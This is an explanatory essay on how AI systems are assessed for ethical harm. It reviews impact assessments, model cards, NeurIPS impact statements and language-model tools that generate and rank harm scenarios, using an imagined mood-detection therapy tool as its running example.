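# Human judgement and machine-generated scenarios in the ethical evaluation of AI systems

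## How AI systems are assessed for ethical harm

An ethical evaluation of an AI system is an attempt to work out whom the system could harm, how badly, and whether that is acceptable, ideally before anyone builds or releases it. Companies, public bodies and researchers evaluate hiring software, medical tools, chatbots and many other systems, and they usually record the results in an impact assessment or a model card. An impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system may benefit or harm, how, and what should be done about it. A model card is a short document stating what an AI model is for, how it performs, and its limits and risks. Both depend on somebody thinking of what might go wrong. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can now write out possible harms in minutes, and researchers disagree about whether this helps people think about harms or lets them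 avoid doing so.

### Impact assessments and model cards

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues compare impact assessments for AI with earlier ones for the environment, human rights, public budgets and privacy. An environmental assessor, for example, estimates how much pollution a river will carry if a project goes ahead and how much it would carry otherwise. The difference is the project's "impact", which is a proxy for the harm people suffer, such as illness or spoiled crops. Metcalf and colleagues warn that AI assessors may settle on measures that suit an organisation but reflect the harm poorly.

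*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2024) defines impact assessment in computing as a systematic process for identifying, assessing and addressing a proposed project's effects on people, organisations and society. Assessment can take place before, during and after development, and it covers benefits and remedies as well as risks (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026, *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*). Choosing when to assess involves a trade-off that the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1982. Early on, developers can change a technology cheaply but cannot foresee its social effects. By the time those effects are clear, change is slow and expensive.

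Some large companies have internal reviewers, and the European Union's AI Act requires risk assessment for some systems. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), a paper on an early tool for generating examples of harm, reports that system engineers or project managers more often do the assessment.

Model cards are a lighter form of assessment. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019, and developers now attach them to models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) includes a template with a section on ethical considerations, where the developer states whether the model involved sensitive data, what risks it carries, how likely and severe they are, which groups they could affect, and what the developer did to reduce them. The instructions for that section do not require the developer to judge whether the risks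 are worth taking.

Most developers leave risks out of their model cards. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 for *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates, usually because the developer had kept the template's default text. Removing the duplicates left 2,672 cards, less than 1% of the total. The share of cards with a risk section had also fallen from 17% in 2022, perhaps because many developers adapt an existing model and reuse its card. These figures show what happens when documentation is voluntary and unchecked, but they are weak evidence about products that companies formally review, because anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face.

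### Four tasks

An ethical evaluation involves four tasks, which call for different abilities:

1. Imagining what could go wrong, and for whom. The product is a set of harm scenarios, each describing how the system could come to harm a particular stakeholder. A stakeholder is anyone who uses the system or is affected by it, including people who never use it.
2. Estimating how likely each harm is and how severe it would be.
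3. Judging whether the result is acceptable, given the benefits and the alternatives.
4. Answering for the decision: giving reasons for it to people who can challenge it, and bearing the consequences if it was wrong.

Researchers divide the assessment of ethical harm into similar stages. Buçinca and colleagues treat anticipating harms as a first step, before cost-benefit analysis and decisions about remedies. Govers and colleagues use three stages from the brainstorming literature, in which a team generates possible impacts, groups them, and then decides what to do about the risks. Metcalf and colleagues discuss accountability, which neither scheme treats as a separate stage. They argue that an assessment produces accountability only if its findings go to a body with the power to demand changes.

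### An example: reading a patient's mood from video

One imaginary product will serve as an example throughout. During a therapist's video call with a patient, software analyses the patient's face and shows the therapist a score for the risk of depression. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a tool of this kind as one of the test cases in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*. They called it MoodCapture, which is also the name of a real research system that looks for depression in photographs from a phone's front camera.

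To imagine harms, an assessor starts with the people involved. In one scenario from the study, a university student comes to a session in serious distress but with a relaxed brow and a slight smile. The software reports low risk, the therapist turns to tips for managing coursework, and the student quits therapy, feeling unseen. An assessor might also consider patients who have learned to hide distress, or whose expressions the software misreads. People who are not patients are also at risk, such as a relative who walks into the camera's view. *FacePsy* (2024), a paper on a related phone system, raises the further problem that some tools of this type send images of people's faces to outside servers.

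Estimating likelihood requires evidence about how well such software works. Islam, Zhang and Bae (2024), in *MoodCam*, recorded the facial behaviour of 25 people during nearly 16,000 uses of their phones over four weeks, and trained models to predict how pleasant or unpleasant their mood was. The models had an AUC between 0.58 and 0.64. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case in which the person's mood was in the target category than to a random case in which it was not. These models therefore ranked between 36% and 42% of such pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for random guessing. The study was small and concerned everyday mood rather than clinical crisis, and a newer system may well do better.

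Even a precise error rate would leave most of the estimate open. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic holds 10,000 sessions a year and that in 200 of them the patient is in crisis. The software gives a falsely reassuring score in 30% of those, which makes 60. In a quarter of the 60, the therapist would have noticed the crisis unaided but relaxes on seeing the score. The tool has then caused 15 missed crises:

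200 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 15

A laboratory test can provide the 30% figure, but the other numbers depend on who the patients are and how therapists behave under pressure, so someone has to measure them at the clinic.

Suppose that the tool also alerts therapists to 40 crises that they would have missed. On a simple count, the tool looks beneficial. But the 15 might be mostly teenagers or people speaking a second language, and the 40 mostly patients whom the clinic already served well. The clinic might have been able to catch the same 40 with a short questionnaire. Patients might not have agreed to the analysis of their faces. Whether to go ahead then depends on how much each of these facts matters, which counting does not settle. "Ethical judgement" here means seeing which features of a case matter morally, weighing them, and reaching a verdict one can give reasons for.

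The last step is establishing who is accountable for the decision. If the student in the scenario is harmed, the family may want an explanation from the therapist, the clinic or the company that sold the software, and each could say another was responsible. An assessment helps only if it records who made the decision, why, and who had the authority to reject it. In some fields, nobody outside the organisation being assessed has that authority. Metcalf and colleagues note that a company that commissions a human rights assessment of itself usually also decides which findings to act on.

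### Why people turned to automation

The fullest record of how AI researchers assess ethical harm unaided comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2020 its organisers required every paper to include a statement of the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. They would not reject a paper because of its statement alone, but reviewers could flag ethical concerns. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), 13 papers went to a panel of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revised the statement or removed problematic data.

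Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, gathered the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. Around 10% of the papers, and 25% in theoretical fields, in effect opted out, for instance by writing "Not applicable". Positive words were more common than negative ones. Word counts are a crude measure, but Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements more closely and found a similar emphasis on the positive. Some statements listed only benefits, and others flatly denied any negative effect. Many researchers treated technical gains such as efficiency as good in themselves, without saying who would benefit. Nanayakkara and colleagues also cite a separate survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on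 the statement.

This was the first year of the requirement, guidance was thin, and the organisers had told theorists that they could opt out, so the statements are not fair evidence that researchers cannot do the work. Ashurst and colleagues also found thoughtful statements, the longest over 4,000 words. In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a question on a checklist. NeurIPS (2025) still told researchers to consider negative effects, and NeurIPS (2026) advised reviewers to reward openness about them.

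Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford read 35 of the 2020 papers while others were still appearing. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) takes the phrase "failures of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for visions of the future too poor to capture what arrives. Researchers tended to think of harm as military misuse, mass disaster or trouble for a company, and to overlook people with little power. They also assumed that only users, never developers, could have bad intentions. In the view of Boyarskaya and her colleagues, checklists do not necessarily help, because a general list can narrow people's idea of what counts as a harm.

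Distant effects are especially easy to miss. In August 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign grades for school-leaving exams that the pandemic had cancelled. About 40% of students received lower grades than expected, poorer students suffered most, and the government withdrew the results after protests. Buçinca and colleagues point out that the damage also reached teachers handling appeals and universities with unexpected numbers of students. To foresee this, people would have had to consider all these groups at once, along with the errors the algorithm might make and the ways officials might use it.

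Developers also overlook some kinds of risk more than others. Rao and colleagues compared the risks in model cards with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures. Fraud, disinformation and other malicious uses accounted for 22% of the recorded harms but only 4% of the risks developers listed. News reports cover sudden harms more than slow ones, so the database is an imperfect measure, but press coverage alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap.

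Lack of training is one obstacle to assessing the ethical harms of AI systems. Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers with experience of industry laboratories, and all but two confused the social effects of their research with the protection of people who take part in studies. Several had formal sessions for brainstorming benefits but nothing comparable for harms. Researchers also described pressure to release products quickly, and many began their impact statements only when a paper was nearly due. Developers who helped design *RiskRAG* (2025), a tool for writing the risk section of a model card, also said they concentrated on technical documentation and often passed over the risks.

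The make-up of the teams also matters, because people with similar lives tend to foresee similar problems. AI research is concentrated in a few places. Of the 1,898 NeurIPS papers in 2020, two-thirds had at least one contributor at a North American institution, and three papers had a contributor at an African one.

Specialists would help, but there are not enough of them. According to *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026), demand for AI assessment in the European Union exceeds what current practice can supply, and in some countries the supervising authorities have little or no technical expertise. In the neighbouring field of privacy, professionals who took part in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) complained of scarce resources, untrained colleagues, and assessments that addressed risks to the organisation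 instead of risks to the people whose data it held.

A program that writes harm scenarios on demand is an obvious response to these problems. It requires little time or training, and users can tell it to consider people unlike anyone on the team. It helps less when assessors already see a harm but keep quiet. One junior researcher whom Deng and colleagues interviewed had worried about teenagers misusing a face-swapping program, but did not mention it because the manager was excited about the project. Others thought that harms were the product team's responsibility. More scenarios would not have changed these people's incentives. A structured questionnaire can also prompt people to think about harms without AI. Two of the researchers had seen little point in assessing their own work, but both identified possible accidental misuses after working through one.

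Zhao and colleagues had a language model write their stories about healthcare AI, and concluded that their work highlighted "the importance of human judgment over automated speculation in ethical evaluation". Automated speculation means having a language model, instead of people, produce harm scenarios. The conclusion may mean that people should imagine the harms themselves, because doing so helps them understand the system. Or it may mean that people should decide what is acceptable and be accountable for that decision, regardless of who or what imagined the harms. If a language model became better than any team at imagining harms, the case for people doing that part themselves would be weaker, but who should decide what is acceptable would still be an open question.

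## How language models generate scenarios of harm

The simplest way to get harm scenarios from a language model is to describe an AI system and ask what could go wrong. Govers and colleagues built a brainstorming tool that works much like this. When a user requests a new risk, the program prompts GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to act as a participant in a brainstorming exercise and write a single risk in under ten words. The prompt includes an example of a bad answer, "Creates bias in the system", and a good one, "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality". Another model searches the web for related incidents.

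The examples are meant to push the model towards detail. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) notes that models often answer a plain request for AI risks with general concerns such as privacy or bias. Designers of more elaborate tools therefore give the model more to work from, such as a grid of people and faults, a situation to act out, or a collection of real incidents.

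### Filling in a matrix

The ethical matrix began as a way to think through the effects of biotechnology in food production. It is a table with a row for each stakeholder. In the version that O'Neil and Gunn proposed for AI, the columns can be principles such as justice, or faults such as a wrong prediction. A group of people usually fills in the cells by discussion. AHA!, the 2023 tool from Buçinca and colleagues, automates much of this:

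1. The user describes the system and its use, for example a company that screens job applicants with AI.
2. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, lists the stakeholders, including indirect ones such as an applicant's family.
3. The user chooses the faults. The main ones are a false positive, where the system reports something that is not there, and a false negative, where it misses something that is.
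4. For each cell, the program writes a vignette, which is a short unfinished story. It might tell the reader to imagine being an applicant whom the system has wrongly found unqualified, and break off at "you may be harmed because".
5. Crowd workers, whom an online platform pays for short tasks, complete the vignette, and so does GPT-3.

The vignettes address the reader as "you" because crowd workers in early trials seemed to engage more deeply with that wording.

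A small matrix for the mood-reading software in the therapist's video call could look like this, with invented harms:

| | A patient in crisis gets a low risk score | A patient who is well gets a high risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The therapist moves on to lighter topics. The patient feels unseen and stops coming. | The score goes into the medical record, and the patient has to explain it to an insurer years later. |
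| Therapist | The therapist sets aside a feeling that something is wrong, and later faces a complaint for trusting the software. | After several false alarms, the therapist ignores all high scores, including correct ones. |
| Patient's relative | The relative hears that the session went well and leaves for the weekend. | The clinic phones the relative, who starts watching the patient closely. The two fall out. |

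A developer thinking only about accuracy might fill in only the patient's row, and the matrix makes the empty rows visible. But both columns here are errors, so the matrix leaves out harms that occur when the software works as intended, such as when an accurate score reaches an employer. The user would have to think of adding a column for those harms.

The grid also grows quickly. Buçinca and colleagues varied each fault by whether it happened once or repeatedly, whether it was severe, and whether the vignette named a type of harm, which made 16 columns. With three stakeholders, this gave 48 vignettes. Each vignette received three answers from the model and three from crowd workers, for a total of 288 harms to read.

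The team applied AHA! to five uses: hiring, loan applications, social media moderation, detection of toxic language in employees' emails, and disease diagnosis. GPT-3 and 98 crowd workers produced 4,113 examples of harm. The researchers judged only 7% not meaningful, because they made no sense or described no actual harm. Crowd workers had written 63% of these, even though the researchers had already asked them to redo around 40% of their answers.

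In the email and social media cases, missed toxic language led to more examples of groups being demeaned or stereotyped, while false accusations led to more examples of lost jobs and opportunities. The types of harm did not differ detectably between repeated and single faults, or between severe faults and those of unspecified severity. The differences in wording may have been too subtle, since some vignettes changed only "a post" to "posts".

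Combining people and the model gave more variety than either alone. In the email case, the crowd described an average of 13.7 kinds of harm per stakeholder, GPT-3 described 14.1, and the two together described 19.2. Some of this gain would come simply from the combined set having about twice as many answers. But the two sources also tended to describe different harms. GPT-3 wrote more about poor service, lost resources and well-being, and the crowd wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and stereotyping. These results describe people and a model in 2022, and a current model might overlap with the crowd more or less than GPT-3 did.

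In *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024) rebuilt the tool without the crowd. They did so because the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights, and small organisations may not be able to afford experts to do this. Their version, AFRIA, uses GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for GPT-3. After describing the harm for a cell, the model answers further prompts about which rights the harm affects, what could reduce it, how severe it is and how likely it is.

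For the same five uses, AFRIA filled 2,189 cells, in which the researchers counted 4,580 harms. About 9% of the cells began with a vignette that was not meaningful. Of the rest, 93.7% contained a meaningful harm, almost the same share as in the AHA! results. The failures often involved mixing up the people in the scenario. In one, the stakeholder was an employee who received toxic emails, but the supposed harm was anxiety because the system had failed to detect the employee's own toxic language.

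The model did much worse on rights. Zhang and colleagues checked 168 cells, and only 58.2% of those with a meaningful vignette named a right that the harm affected. In one case, the model wrote that a hiring manager's right to non-discrimination was at risk, when the applicants were facing the discrimination. To name a right correctly, the model has to connect a specific person and event to a legal concept, whereas a harm only has to be plausible.

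This problem persists in newer models. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) describes a test of legal reasoning about human rights, with scenarios checked by human rights lawyers and practitioners. Leading models answered about 50% to 57% of the questions correctly, and on closed-form questions they did worst at detecting violations. The test is harder and more formal than AFRIA's task, so the percentages are not comparable. Later matrix tools have also reintroduced human input. *ECHO* (2025) combines language models with crowd workers on the grounds that models alone cannot capture stakeholders' lived experience.

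### Simulating people and events

A matrix cell contains one person and one fault, but harm often develops through a series of reactions. For example, a therapist glances at a score, the patient notices, and the conversation changes. Zhao and colleagues had a language model simulate such sequences and then turn them into stories.

They started with 38 ideas for consumer health tools, taken from *Wired* magazine, companies' product descriptions and medical research papers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a technical outline of each tool and then ten situations in which someone might use it. Each situation has seven parts. For the mood-reading software they might be:

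- capability: scoring the risk of depression from a patient's face
- user: a therapist
- subject: a university student
- context: a weekly video session
- benefit: early warning of a crisis
- harm: a missed crisis
- path to failure: the student smiles out of politeness, and the therapist trusts the low score

Next, a single model plays all the characters. At each turn it writes a character's private thoughts, visible actions and speech, and marks them differently so that the program can tell them apart. A "world agent", the same kind of model playing the surroundings, decides what happens when a character acts. In the paper's example, Dr Patel opens a tab for cultural assessment during a video session. The world agent responds with a stress score of 7.3 out of 10, signs of a tense jaw and a flat voice, and a warning that the patient may be masking emotion in a way the software associates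 with Southeast Asian patients. The patient, Jordan, sees the score and becomes hesitant. Dr Patel's next turn takes this into account. At the end, a model condenses the whole log into a five-sentence story.

Zhao and colleagues compared these stories with ones that GPT-4o had planned and written in a single step. GPT-4o also judged the stories on creativity, coherence, engagement, relevance and likelihood. Gemma, an open model from Google, won 91% of the comparisons on average with the full method. It also won 73% with the single-step method, so much of its success came from the choice of model. GPT-4o won 65% against its own single-step stories when it used the full method. The simulated surroundings mattered more than the characters, since Gemma's win rate fell to 73% without the simulated course of events but only to 85% without the role-play. Two graduate students who read 100 pairs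 of stories for each model and method also preferred the full method.

These results concern the quality of the stories. "Likelihood" meant only that a story showed realistic behaviour with meaningful consequences, and nobody checked how often such events occur. The model invented the stress score, the tense jaw and Jordan's hesitation. It had also named the harm before the role-play began, since harm is one of the seven parts. The simulation therefore does less to find new harms than to show how a harm could come about, which may be what readers need to think further.

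Zhou and colleagues use simulation to find harms. They criticise AHA! and similar tools for treating the model as a single expert, which tends to produce plausible but familiar risks. Their tool creates a group of simulated participants, each a language model told to answer as a person of a given description would. The group starts with a few obvious roles, such as developer, user and regulator. Each participant then names others who affect the system or are affected by it, and those name others in turn, until nobody new appears or the program reaches a limit. For the mood-reading software, a simulated therapist might name the clinic's insurer, and the insurer might name employers who pay for the cover.

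The program links the participants in a "small-world" network, in which most links join closely related roles and a few join distant ones. The participants pass ideas about risks along these links. The program then ranks the risks, giving more weight to those raised by participants who lie on many of the shortest routes between others, because someone who connects separate groups may notice problems that each group misses.

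Zhou and colleagues tried this on a companion chatbot. On a five-point scale, the risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than those from a single model, and 0.5 points higher than those from another method with several simulated participants. They were no less plausible or severe. The test covered only one use, and other kinds of system may benefit less. The researchers intend the tool to help prepare for work with the people affected, not to replace that work.

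A discussion among simulated people can be convincing without being accurate. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested such simulations against real outcomes, using 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. The models had to predict whether a policy would pass, whom it would affect, and whether it would help or harm them. Training for the task and keeping all the evidence in one place worked better than dividing the work among several simulated agents. The agents influenced one another mainly by raising options that others had not considered, not by persuasion. That may be enough for someone who wants a longer list of possible harms, but it gives no reason to think that the harms the agents agree on are the likely ones.

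### Drawing on recorded incidents and news

Other tools start from harms that people have already reported. Most use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to a language model to use in its answer.

Given a description of a new model, *RiskRAG* searches the 2,672 model cards with distinct risk sections and 649 cases from the AI Incident Database for those with the most similar descriptions. GPT-4o then rewrites their risks in a standard form, drops those that do not apply and adapts the others. For example, if the new model was trained on Chinese text, a warning that a model underrepresents cultures that do not use English becomes a warning about cultures that do not use Chinese. Finally, the program matches each risk to the relevant uses among four likely uses of the model. These come from a tool described in *ExploreGen*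 (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024), which prompts GPT-4 to generate uses for a technology across 46 areas of life.

RiskRAG's developers tested its search on 215 popular models by checking whether it could recover the risks listed on their existing cards. Using the ten most similar cards, it found 75% of those risks, but only 20% of the risks it retrieved matched anything on the card. Many cards are incomplete, however, and when the developers read the results for ten models, most of the additional risks were relevant. A harder problem is that the test measures agreement with what model developers already write, and they seldom write about malicious use. RiskRAG includes incident reports partly to fill such gaps.

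Similar wording is not always a good guide to which incidents matter. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, describe a tool that compares products with past incidents feature by feature. It covers 10,443 AI products and 2,034 incidents. GPT-4o assigns each of them a value for eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the kind of user. The program then scores how relevant an incident is to a product:

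relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 otherwise. The similarity of their descriptions is s, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The weights, β, come from training on 40,000 pairs that GPT-4o rated for relevance. For example, a shared type of technology has a weight of 1.18, and a shared way of interacting with the user, such as voice, has a weight of 0.49. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, along with a generated scenario of how something similar could happen with the new product.

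For an email marketing tool, this method found a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A search based only on similar wording had returned an incident in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge. For a digital wallet, the method found a case in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. That incident would also be relevant to the therapy software, although it involved no video, because Character AI and the therapy software both hold intimate information.

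GPT-4o rated the tool's choice above the simpler search's in 86.2% of 246 comparisons, and in 85.3% of 150 comparisons with products that appeared after the training data ended. This evidence is limited because GPT-4o also supplied the training ratings, so the tool had been trained to make choices that GPT-4o would rate highly. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o's ratings on 86%. After 21 people had tried the tool, Tang and colleagues added 13 more features that these users considered important, including which vulnerable groups a product affects and what safeguards it has.

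News reports are a much larger source. In *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) collected 91,930 English-language articles about AI from 266 outlets in 30 countries. They used GPT-3.5 to extract descriptions of technologies and the harms reported in the articles. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, by training it further on these examples so that its answers would resemble them. Such extraction seems fairly reliable. In a related project, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), GPT-4o captured the reported harms in 48 of the 50 articles that the researchers checked.

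The tuned model's answers were closer to the news than those of GPT-4, which had not been tuned this way. About 7% of the harms in the news sample concerned the governance of AI, such as a lack of regulation, compared with 6% for the tuned model and under 1% for GPT-4, which wrote far more about economic effects. When asked about driverless cars, GPT-4 mentioned drivers losing their jobs, while the tuned model mentioned accidents.

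GPT-4 may still have been able to think of accidents, because the prompt asked for only one harm and the test therefore measured which harm came first. A user who asked for twenty would probably have seen both. Nine percent of the tuned model's answers were not harms at all, compared with none of GPT-4's. News coverage also has gaps. Nearly two-thirds of the articles came from the United States and India, and Allaham and colleagues found little about alienation or the loss of personal agency, which scholars of technology often discuss. The student who quietly quits therapy after a false low score would be unlikely to make the news.

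### From listing harms to estimating them

Several of these tools also rank or rate the harms, but with little evidence. AFRIA rated almost every harm as both severe and likely. Its likelihood prompt described the harm but not how often the system makes mistakes, so the model had little basis for its ratings. RiskRAG ranks a risk higher if it applies to more of the four imagined uses or has already caused a real incident. RiskLens displays ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, which users can change. None of these tools could supply the figures needed for the clinic in the earlier example, such as how often the software wrongly reassures a therapist who would otherwise have noticed a crisis.

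*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) has the more limited goal of checking whether published evidence supports a claimed risk. Its program takes a use of AI and one of 24 types of risk, and splits the claim that the risk applies into smaller claims about parts of the system. It then searches the web for evidence on each, and accepts the original claim if the evidence supports more than half of the smaller ones.

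The researchers tested LITMUS on 200 real incidents and 120 invented pairs in which the risk should not apply. For comparison, they gave the same claims to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, without the search for evidence. When the claim was that the risk did not apply, LITMUS wrongly found a risk in 11 of the 120 harmless pairs, compared with 55 for the open model, but it missed 23 of the 200 real risks, while the open model missed none. When the claim was that the risk did apply, the two performed almost identically, with 33 false alarms for LITMUS and 32 for the open model. The advantage of searching for evidence therefore depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the claim.

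Relying on published evidence can cause LITMUS to miss real risks. The property company Zillow closed its home-buying business after its software predicted prices inaccurately. LITMUS missed this risk because it found research papers reporting highly accurate price predictions and treated them as evidence against it. Papers reporting accurate detection of depression could similarly lead it to reject the risk of inaccurate detection at a particular clinic. LITMUS also rejects risks for which it finds no evidence, which makes it less likely to identify new kinds of harm. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that a risk nobody has written about may be the most important one to raise. They add that well-informed experts can disagree about whether a risk is relevant because the answer depends partly on values, and they leave the value judgements to human reviewers.

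Severity, in the sense of how bad people think a harm would be, is easier to estimate than likelihood. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) had members of the public rate stories about harms from AI in the media, and adjusted a language model so that its ratings matched theirs. A model then rewrites each story as if certain policies were in force, such as a duty to label AI-generated news, and the adjusted model rates the new version. The estimated benefit of the policies is the drop in severity and in the number of people affected. For political manipulation alone there were 31 possible measures, which allow more than two billion combinations, too many for people to rate. Barnett and colleagues stress that the result is perceived harm reduction, not actual reduction. For the therapy software, such a model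 might predict that the public would consider a missed crisis worse than an unnecessary phone call, but it could not predict how many of either to expect.

ExploreGen's output comes closest to a verdict on whether a use is acceptable. Herdel and colleagues used it to list uses of facial recognition and classify them under the EU's AI Act. Of 138 uses, it labelled 10 as prohibited, 66 as high-risk and 62 as limited or low risk. At least two of three compliance experts agreed with the label in 94.5% of cases. But the experts saw the model's label and reasoning before giving their own view, and Herdel and colleagues suspect that some simply accepted it. The experts agreed with one another only moderately. For example, two wanted to move the identification of suspects in recorded video from high-risk to prohibited because of privacy, while the third wanted to move it to low risk because the police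 need evidence. A legal category also answers only part of the ethical question, since a clinic may lawfully use a tool that it would do better to refuse.

The table shows how fully each tool performs the first three tasks of an ethical evaluation. None performs the fourth, which is taking responsibility for the decision.

| Tool | Imagining harms | Estimating likelihood and severity | Judging acceptability |
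|---|---|---|---|
| AHA!, from Buçinca and colleagues | Yes, with crowd workers | No | No |
| AFRIA, from Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Tries, but rates nearly everything high | No |
| Story simulation, from Zhao and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Stakeholder network, from Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Ranks risks by who raised them | No |
| *RiskRAG* | Yes, from model cards and incidents | Ranks risks by uses affected and past incidents | No |
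| RiskLens, from Tang and colleagues | Yes, from incidents | Suggests ratings that users can change | No |
| News-tuned model, from Allaham and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| LITMUS, from Tirupathi and colleagues | No, starts from a list of risks | Checks for published evidence | No, leaves it to reviewers |
| Policy simulation, from Barnett and colleagues | Yes, rewrites existing scenarios | Predicts how severe the public would find a harm | No, leaves it to policymakers |
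| ExploreGen, from Herdel and colleagues | Imagines uses, not harms | Assigns a legal risk category | In part, by labelling some uses as prohibited |

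## The difference between speculation and judgement

Most of what these tools produce is speculation. Bioethicists also use the word neutrally, although in ordinary speech it often means a guess passed off as knowledge. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (Johnson and Romanis, 2023) takes its definition from Racine and colleagues, who describe speculation as trying to foresee scenarios and their outcomes from assumptions that nobody can yet verify. On this definition, a scenario is speculative if it lacks evidence, however ordinary its content. The story of the student who smiles politely, gets a low risk score and quits therapy is speculation until someone has evidence that such things happen.

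### Evidence, prediction and fiction

Speculation is easy to confuse with evidence of past harm, with prediction, and with fiction meant to provoke thought. The table gives an invented example of each for the mood-reading software.

| Kind of statement | Example | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of past harm | Last spring the software gave a student in crisis a low score, and the therapist ended the session early. | Check the clinic's records. |
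| Prediction | Next year the software will give low scores to 30% of patients in crisis. | Wait a year and count. |
| Speculation | A student in crisis might smile out of politeness, get a low score and quit therapy. | Ask whether each step could happen, and look for evidence on any of them. |
| Fiction meant to provoke thought | Employers scan every worker's face each morning, and people practise looking cheerful before they leave home. | Argue that it raises no question worth discussing. |

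A statement can move from one row to another as evidence comes in. If a laboratory measured how often polite smiles fool the software, that step of the student's story could become a prediction, but the therapist's reaction would still be speculation.

The last row has its own tradition, called speculative design. In *Speculative Everything*, Dunne and Raby (2013) consider predicting the future of technology pointless because such predictions have so often been wrong. They use "what if" scenarios to get people talking about which futures they want and which they don't, so a scenario's value does not depend on whether it comes true. They distinguish probable futures, which will happen unless something like a war or a financial crash intervenes, from plausible ones, which could happen, and from those that are merely possible. Their own scenarios may be far-fetched, but they should be scientifically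 possible and have a believable path from the present, so that viewers can connect them to their own lives.

Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics, turned this kind of fiction into a classroom exercise called the Black Mirror Writers Room, after the television series about technologies that go wrong. In small groups, students choose an issue, such as online harassment, and consider where the technology might go, what harm could follow and whose story would best convey the warning. They then write a short blurb for an imaginary episode. In one episode, an autistic applicant who does not make eye contact fails an AI job interview and can never get work. In another, an app that has replaced doctors does not recognise a new pandemic. Students also discuss a "Light Mirror", or how people could prevent the future they imagined.

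For *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*, Klassen and Fiesler (2022) interviewed 12 university instructors who had used this or a similar exercise. The instructors found that students enjoyed it and connected it to what they had read. Most of the instructors had volunteered or had already spoken publicly about using the exercise, and nobody measured what the students learned, so the interviews are better evidence of its appeal than of its effects. In an essay for How We Get To Next, Fiesler responds to computer scientists who complained that describing the possible harms of their research would require speculation. Fiesler agrees, and considers this a reason to teach people to speculate.

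Zhao and colleagues place their generated stories in this tradition and say the stories should prompt reflection, not predict outcomes. But they also had judges score the stories for likelihood, and readers can easily take a realistic story about a nearly finished product as a forecast.

### Nordmann's critique of speculative ethics

The best-known objection to speculation in ethics comes from a debate about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In the early 2000s its promoters talked of endless life and machines that read thoughts, and ethicists began to discuss whether these would be good things. Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, a philosopher of science, criticised both the supporters and the opponents of such technologies for taking part. The main argument has four premises:

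1. The discussion begins with a conditional: if a certain technology came to exist, it would raise a certain moral problem.
2. As the discussion goes on, people stop asking whether the technology will exist and treat the problem as one they must deal with now.
3. People have a limited amount of ethical concern to give.
4. Concern spent on incredible futures is therefore lost to technologies that already affect people.

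Nordmann concludes that ethicists should start from the present, and ask why anyone should accept a given promise about the future.

Nordmann illustrates the second premise with research on ageing. It is fair to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already complicit in murder. This removes the uncertainty and turns a remote possibility into a duty to support the research. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where the public and politicians first asked whether the trend was real and then what could stop it. On the fourth premise, Nordmann points out that ethicists were discussing imaginary thought-reading devices while doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, which sends current into the brain and can change a patient's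 mood.

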